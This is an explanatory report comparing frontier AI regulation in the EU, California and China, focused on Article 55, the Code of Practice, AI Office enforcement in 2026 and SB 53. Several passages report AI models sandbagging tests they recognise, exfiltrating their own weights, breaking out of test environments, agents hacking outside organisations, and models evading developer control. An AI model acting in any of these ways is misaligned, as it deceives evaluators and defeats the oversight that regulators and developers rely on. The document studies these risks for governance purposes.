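# Disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties for frontier AI developers in the EU, California and China

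## What disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties ask of a developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks without human direction. In 2025 the European Union, California and China each introduced rules or guidance for frontier developers. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* began to apply in August. In September California's governor signed the state Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), and China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Framework 2.0), which is not legally binding.

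The three texts cover overlapping dangers under different names. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which also covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society.

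Disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties also differ in what a developer has to do. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives people with basic scientific training real help in making a pathogen. The developer publishes an accurate account of the finding and releases the model the same day with no safeguard against that use. Has the developer broken the law?

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or report information. A developer can meet it without making the model any safer, just as a food manufacturer can comply with a labelling law by printing the true amount of salt on a tin of soup without reducing it.

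A risk-mitigation duty, which lawyers also call a substantive duty, requires the developer to reduce the risk. Disclosing a risk it has left in place is no defence. Likewise, a factory that emits more sulphur than its limit allows is in breach even if it reports every kilogram.

The process duty lies between these two. It requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan, but leaves most of the plan's content to the firm. American chemical plants have worked under such a duty since 1992. Their managers must study what could go wrong in each process and write operating procedures to prevent it, but the regulator doesn't write the procedures for them. If an AI law takes this form, whether the truthful developer has broken it depends on the developer's own plan. The release is a breach if the plan ruled out releasing any model with this capability, but not if the plan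 only required senior managers to meet before release and they did.

Conversely, a developer that finds a danger, fixes it and tells nobody has met a risk-mitigation duty but may well have broken a disclosure duty. Neither duty is a stricter version of the other, so a legislature that wants developers to both reduce risks and disclose them has to impose both duties.

### Why regulators let firms write the plan

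The regulatory literature offers an argument for process duties, which can look like a favour to industry. The standard source is *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which gave the approach its name. It sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology-based rule governs how the firm acts, for instance by requiring a certain filter. A performance-based rule, such as an emission limit, governs the firm's output. A management-based rule governs the firm's planning. In the terms used here, the required filter and the emission limit are both risk-mitigation duties, while management-based regulation is the process duty.

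Their main example was meat inspection. For most of the twentieth century, American inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which does not detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at every step of processing, find the points where it could control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits and correct any failure. The Department also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, but testing alone was not enough, because inspectors can sample only a little of the meat and some of it has to ship before the results are back.

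Coglianese and Lazer drew a general rule from cases like this. A performance standard requires an output that the government can measure at reasonable cost, and a technology standard requires similar firms whose methods stay fairly stable. Where neither condition holds, the firm knows far more than the regulator about what would work, and it makes sense to use the firm's knowledge. Frontier AI seems to fit that description rather well. No instrument measures the probability that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty event, and developers change their training methods and safeguards from one release to the next.

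A regulator who knows too little to write the rules may also know too little to judge a firm's plan. Coglianese and Lazer wrote that where a firm would not carry out a good plan voluntarily, the regulator needs to see the data behind the plan, have the technical skill to tell whether the plan fits the data, and be able to check that the firm follows the plan.

They use a small model of the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it learns only after planning. *E(M)* is the value of *M* it expects before planning. Without a law, the firm plans if *E(M)* exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out positive. The law can add an expected penalty *P1* for failing to plan and another, *P2*, for planning but not following through. If the plan would lose money, the firm will carry it out only if *P2* is larger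 than the loss.

Some laws set only *P1*. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan, on the theory that many will find savings once they look. Coglianese and Lazer thought that firms more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to follow through, so the law has to compel both.

Requiring firms to act on what planning uncovers, without requiring the planning itself, can backfire, as their example shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. *E(M)* is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, on which the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million. *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. An AI developer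 legally bound to follow its own plan is in a similar position. It has a reason to write an undemanding plan and to avoid searching too hard for the dangerous capability that would trigger the expensive safeguards.

Disclosure rules are harder to classify in this scheme. Coglianese and Lazer treated information as the goal in itself when a rule is meant to inform the public. When a rule is meant to make managers notice and worry about what their firm is doing, they counted it as an elementary kind of management-based regulation, since a firm has to gather information before it can manage anything. A disclosure duty may therefore change conduct without ordering any change. How often disclosure duties or process duties change conduct is an empirical question. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that management-based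 strategies were unlikely to produce results reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Which models the rules cover

Both the EU and California use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, to identify in advance the most capable models for regulation. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is therefore presumed to have systemic risk under the EU Act but is not covered by SB 53.

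Neither compute threshold measures danger, but compute is useful because a developer knows the figure early. According to Recital 112 in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute up front. A provider must therefore notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. A capability test would be closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can run one only once the model exists.

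The EU's threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider above the threshold may contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California has no equivalent of either procedure, but it adds a size test. Most of the weightier duties in SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

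Both legislatures expected their compute thresholds to become outdated. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to cover. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission can amend it. In California, changing the threshold would require a new statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, after which it sends recommendations to the Legislature. The Legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it might then have to legislate again.

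### Tests, weights and safety frameworks

The developer in the opening case knew that its model was dangerous because it had run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that companies most often test whether a model can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or automate AI research. The methods vary. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

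A low score on such a test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. Evaluators call the effort to draw it out elicitation, and only seven of the twelve company policies in METR's survey included a commitment to it.

Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave or bypass its safeguards. For example, if a model knows a great deal about pathogens but refuses to discuss them, adversarial testing shows whether testers can overcome the refusal.

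All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer built around its own service. Rules about dangerous models therefore also cover computer security.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR surveyed, requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical".

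Companies wrote these frameworks before any law required them. METR dates the idea to its own work in 2023; Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable aspect of its framework was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Nine of these included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

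A company can change its voluntary policy unilaterally. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Such changes matter more now than in 2023 because legislators have built on these documents. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which gives providers one way to show compliance with Article 55, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, much as the company frameworks already did.

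### Binding rules and enforced rules

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a step from company policy towards law. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. If the developer in the opening case had signed, and if its thresholds covered help with pathogens, it would have broken its promise but not the law, because the commitments are voluntary.

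Whether a duty concerns disclosure or risk mitigation is separate from whether it is legally binding, though people often confuse the two. For example, the Seoul promise addresses the risk itself but is voluntary, whereas a statute can require only a truthful report and still bind everyone it covers.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties on providers of these models, including those in Article 55, began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until a year later. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a developer weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten, the maximum expected penalty per violation is $100,000 for a company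 with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit would presumably cost it more than the fine.

A single regime can contain several kinds of duty, so the table gives the main ones.

| Regime | Main kind of duty | Binding? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Risk mitigation, with duties to test models and report serious incidents | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
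| California: SB 53 | Disclosure and process | Yes | California Attorney General |
| China: Framework 2.0 | Recommended risk-mitigation measures | No, technical guidance | None |

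## The EU: Article 55 and the first months of its enforcement

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Of these four duties, only reporting is a disclosure duty. Reducing risks and protecting the model are risk-mitigation duties.

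### The four duties

Under Article 55(1)(a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. It is hard for a test to be both standardised and state of the art, because standardising a test takes years and evaluators change their methods with each generation of models. In practice, "state of the art" probably matters more. For example, a provider would struggle to defend using a multiple-choice virology quiz if its competitors were testing how their models plan laboratory work.

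The point does not specify who does the testing. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges the provider of a very capable model to have outside experts test it, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That obligation is in the Code of Practice, with exceptions, but not in Article 55.

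Article 55(1)(b), the central provision of the EU regime, requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, arising from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. The provider has to act before the model has harmed anyone, because the risk need only be possible. The duty also appears to start before release, because it covers risks from development, although lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to a model that a company is still testing.

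A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that other companies build on those models. Libel by a model, for example, is not a systemic risk, because a much smaller model could also libel somebody. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gave examples of large-scale harm, including nuclear and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights and AI that escapes human control.

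Article 55(1)(b) does not define how far the provider must reduce such a risk. It contains no figure and no comparison with other products or with the model's benefits. An AI developer therefore has to argue that its mitigation was enough, without a fixed limit like the one a factory manager can look up for sulphur.

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Act's general definition of a serious incident covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss is not a serious incident under that definition. Article 55(3) applies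 the Act's confidentiality rules to the information the AI Office obtains, so the public may learn nothing about an incident that a provider has reported in full.

The last duty, in Article 55(1)(d), is to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The concerns in Recital 115 are accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, and attempts to get round the model's safety measures.

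### How the Code of Practice turns "mitigate" into steps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the practical instructions that Article 55 lacks. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers whose models have systemic risk. The Commission and the member states have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

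A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter first writes a safety framework covering its models in general. It must have the framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. The company then applies the framework to each model. It must do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and it must also run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when it decides to give more employees access.

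**Identifying the risks.** The company draws up a list of the systemic risks that its model might create. Four risks must always be on that list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as large-scale attacks on critical systems;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

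The company can't exclude any of these risks on the grounds that it is far-fetched. It also has to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but it has more discretion over those.

For each risk, the company collects outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. They must also allow for the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose because it has recognised a test. The Code requires more on this point than several companies in METR's survey had volunteered.

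Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which the company judges the remaining risk low enough to proceed. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. The company must then explain why a model that meets the criteria poses an acceptable risk.

Under the Code, a company must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, for improvements after the test and for safeguards that attackers may defeat. Suppose a company's upper cyber tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of simulated break-ins without human help, and its new model completes 52%. The company knows that users of its previous models found better ways of prompting after release, which added about 10 percentage points to the score. With a margin of 10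 points, it must treat the new model as having reached the tier.

The chapter comes closest to a prohibition in its rule on whether to proceed with a model. A signatory may continue developing, offering or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks, which may require adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model, keeping it off the market or recalling it, and then assess them again. The same applies if the signatory can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable.

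Safeguards must be appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor users' requests and the model's answers, or release the model in stages. For security, it sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include outside groups and insiders. The measures also guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little.

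The company sets out its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for proceeding in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report has to state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can check the company's summary against them. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim report. Unlike a company selling a new medicine in the EU, it doesn't have to wait for approval.

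**Using outside evaluators.** Before releasing a model, a company must have independent evaluators test it in addition to its own staff. The Code exempts a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and a company that searched early and properly for qualified evaluators but found none. Such a company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

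The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. They run from the day the company learns that its model was, or probably was, involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
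| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The row on cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act's general definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention them. The deadlines have a practical weakness. The company is supposed to look for incidents, but the two-day or fifteen-day period for reporting one starts only when the company finds it.

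### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Most of this procedure amounts to a process duty. Its weak point is that the company that wants to sell the model writes the acceptance criteria, which determine whether the model may be released. As Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict, the company has a reason to set the tiers high, choose a small margin and call the result justified.

The EU rules impose more than a pure process duty, because Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risk. Signing the Code doesn't replace compliance with that article, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also noted. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the Model Report, and if it finds the criteria too lax, it can conclude that the company has not mitigated the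 risk, even though the company followed its own plan exactly.

The EU AI Act grants a "presumption of conformity" to a company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The regulator starts by assuming that such a company has complied, as far as the standard covers the duty. Article 55(2) grants no such presumption to a company that relies on a code of practice, so until a harmonised standard exists, even a signatory that follows the code fully is open to challenge.

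Two companies could have equally capable models that help users attack power grids. If the first sets its cyber tier at a level its model has passed and releases the model anyway, it has broken the Code and very likely the law. If the second sets its tier so high that its model falls well below it, it has followed its own framework. That would protect it under a pure process duty but not under Article 55, because the AI Office can reject the tier. The Office would have to explain why the tier was too high, which requires its own view of what the model can do and how much danger is too much.

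After a meeting of EU telecoms ministers on 1 December 2026, Virkkunen said that providers may not continue to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Article 55 does not contain this stricter rule. Her statement is close to the Code's rule on whether to proceed, which only signatories have accepted. She may well be right that a duty to mitigate implies a duty to stop when mitigation fails, but a company facing a ban would have good reason to contest that reading in court.

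Article 55 requires companies to mitigate risk, but in practice it works by requiring them to follow a process. Whether it comes to require more than that depends on whether the AI Office is willing to overrule a company's judgement of its own product. As of early December 2026, no rejection of a company's acceptance criteria was publicly known.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, as Arab 48 reported from the Commission's list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in the summer of 2025, and objected to the Code's copyright rules as overreach. It must therefore show in another way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For Article 55, it is in the same position as the full signatories.

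Meta didn't sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit, since the Code covers safety margins, interim reports and sample outputs, which the Act never mentions. But a company probably gains little certainty by relying on Article 55 alone, because that article is far less specific than the Code.

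A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. Article 55(2) requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work.

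The Act relaxes some documentation duties for models whose weights are published under an open licence, but Arab 48 pointed out that these exemptions do not extend to models with systemic risk. A model's release date matters more than its licence. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period until August 2027, so the AI Office has to look at the particular model as well as the company.

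### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce Article 55. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had met with the Commission four or five times about its own model, Mythos, but they had not agreed on access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. At that time, the British government's AI Security Institute was the only authority that had tested Mythos directly.

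On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These powers build on one another, and the Act attaches conditions to each.

The Commission can request information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

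Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so if the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of outside scientists. The European Commission set out the details in an implementing regulation on 20 July 2026, which entered into force on 10 August. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators may ask for the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it. They can have every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more if they need it. The company may not add technical limits that substantially hinder the evaluation.

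The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the company could see the questions and prepare its model for the next round. When choosing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the company or another provider in at least the previous twelve months. This may narrow the choice considerably, since many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the developers.

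Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office therefore ordinarily asks questions, tests the model and then orders the company to reduce the risk, a process that model development could easily outpace.

In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission could keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. A developer planning a launch would probably fear this more than any of the AI Office's other new powers, since a delay of several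 months could cost it more than a fine.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The same ceiling applies to a company that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or disobeys an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine.

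Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The Commission can choose when to use this power, and a company that hears nothing from the AI Office is free to launch, so the EU regime is not a licensing system.

### What the AI Office did between August and December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday, 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model providers before the AI Office, so he has probably seen the letters. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August, from a conversation with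 Virkkunen, that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

According to Mondaq, the requests fell into two groups. The first covered safety and security, including how companies protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models in use. The second covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead attached the figure of more than 30 to the safety questions, and added that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's account is safer to follow because it is more detailed and distinguishes between the two groups, but it does not specify how many companies were asked about their handling of systemic risk. The Commission did not publish the companies' names.

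Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He took the letters to mean that it now expected providers to have already checked whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. If he is right, the AI Office is using the voluntary Code to assess all providers, including those that haven't signed it.

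By mid-September the Commission had begun publicly discussing stronger measures. After several incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments, a spokesman said it was high time that providers put their affairs in order and got control of their most advanced models. He added that the law allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, but he did not announce a recall or name a model that might face one. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise, also wrote that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

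On 9 October the Commission's panel of outside scientists held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the agenda also included whether people can still monitor what models do and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office had asked providers, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

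Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, summarised that report but could not confirm it independently. According to this account, both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging those documents insufficient. The word "investigating" is ambiguous here because the implementing regulation distinguishes between gathering information and opening proceedings that can end in a fine. The Commission can gather information for as long as it likes without opening proceedings. On 9 November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could begin.

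She did so on a visit to Lisbon, where she disclosed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards. All the companies had replied to the August requests, and the Commission was still analysing their replies.

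She explained the second round by saying that, although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission did not have the full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Under the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), a company can't report what it doesn't know. And if the Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been, the earlier reports had not given it a total.

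At the ministers' meeting on 1 December, Virkkunen promised that the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers. Up to then, the only reported steps had been questions and warnings, with no fines, orders to mitigate a risk or restrictions on a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must read the answers, test the model and hear the company before it acts, so the absence of a penalty is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will eventually be.

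### The case that the duty is vague and the office understaffed

Critics of Article 55 can point to its vague wording. It requires "adequate" cybersecurity, reporting without "undue" delay and mitigation of "possible" risks, and the Code adds "appropriate" safeguards and "acceptable" risk. These terms all depend on somebody's judgement, so companies can't tell in advance whether they have done enough, and those that don't want to comply can always argue that they have. The vagueness also makes it harder to punish a company, because the Commission has to show that it broke the rule intentionally or negligently, and its lawyers would argue that it couldn't have been negligent when the requirement was unclear.

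A reasonable explanation for the Act's general wording is that nobody knew where to draw a precise line. A test score fixed in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, would have referred to tests that the best models have long since mastered. General wording lets the standard rise as evaluators learn more, without a new statute. Under a precise rule, companies would also know exactly how far they could go without a penalty. General wording prevents this, and it stops a company from using its own paperwork as an excuse, as the example of the two cyber tiers showed.

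That answer depends on the regulator, because vague wording helps the company unless someone competent decides what it requires in the public's interest. Coglianese and Lazer wanted a regulator in this position to have both data and skill. The AI Office has had a legal right to the data since August 2026, but the more serious objection is that it may not have the staff to use it.

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, replying to a question from the European Parliament in the first half of 2026, put the AI Office's staff at more than 140, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. If the unit supervised only the twelve companies that METR counts as having published safety frameworks, it would have between three and four people for each. They would have to read the frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents, run evaluations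 and prepare cases that can survive in court. The companies employ far larger teams on the models being supervised.

The Commission can reply that it doesn't rely on those 40 alone. Its Scientific Panel has 60 members, including Yoshua Bengio, and can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. In the summer of 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification of AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission, the Office also opened a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. That channel may matter more than its modest place in the press release suggests, because employees can report incidents that a company has overlooked or kept quiet about.

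These additions help with expertise more than with capacity. According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members work in academia and all serve in a personal capacity, so they can advise on how to test a model but can't staff a permanent testing team. Testing at this level also takes a great deal of computing power. At the December meeting, Dimitris Papastergiou, the Greek minister for digital governance, proposed that the AI Office use the EU's publicly supported AI computing centres to check the safeguards independently, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*. He objected to letting technology companies decide how much risk a society can bear. His proposal suggests that at least one government thought the AI Office did not yet have the resources to do this checking.

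Virkkunen considers the Act sufficient. In October she said that existing rules can deal with rogue systems, as Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reported. Her case is strong on the powers alone. The Commission has also shown that it will fine large American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for big platforms, according to etailment. But in a competition case the Commission can observe much of the conduct from outside, such as how a search engine ranks its results. To show that a company accepted too much risk from a model, the AI Office would have to examine the model itself and reach a better-founded judgement than the people who built it.

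## California: what SB 53 makes developers publish, report and obey

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans, follow them and report the most serious incidents. Unlike Article 55 of the EU AI Act, it imposes no general duty to mitigate risk. If a developer's plan allows too much risk, the EU's AI Office can act on that ground alone, but California's Attorney General cannot do so under SB 53.

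Some duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above the Act's compute threshold. Others apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
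|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write it, publish it, comply with it and review it at least once a year |
| Transparency report at each release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risk from internal use of models | No duty | Summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
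| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no gagging contracts | An anonymous internal reporting channel |

SB 53's fine for breaking these duties applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a covered model and hid a fatal incident would break the law without owing the fine. The Attorney General might still sue it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. The gap probably matters little now, because few companies with revenue below $500 million can afford the computing needed to train a covered model. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) counted only five companies subject to the bill when the governor signed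 it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

### Which dangers count as catastrophic

The figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, are only part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

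- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

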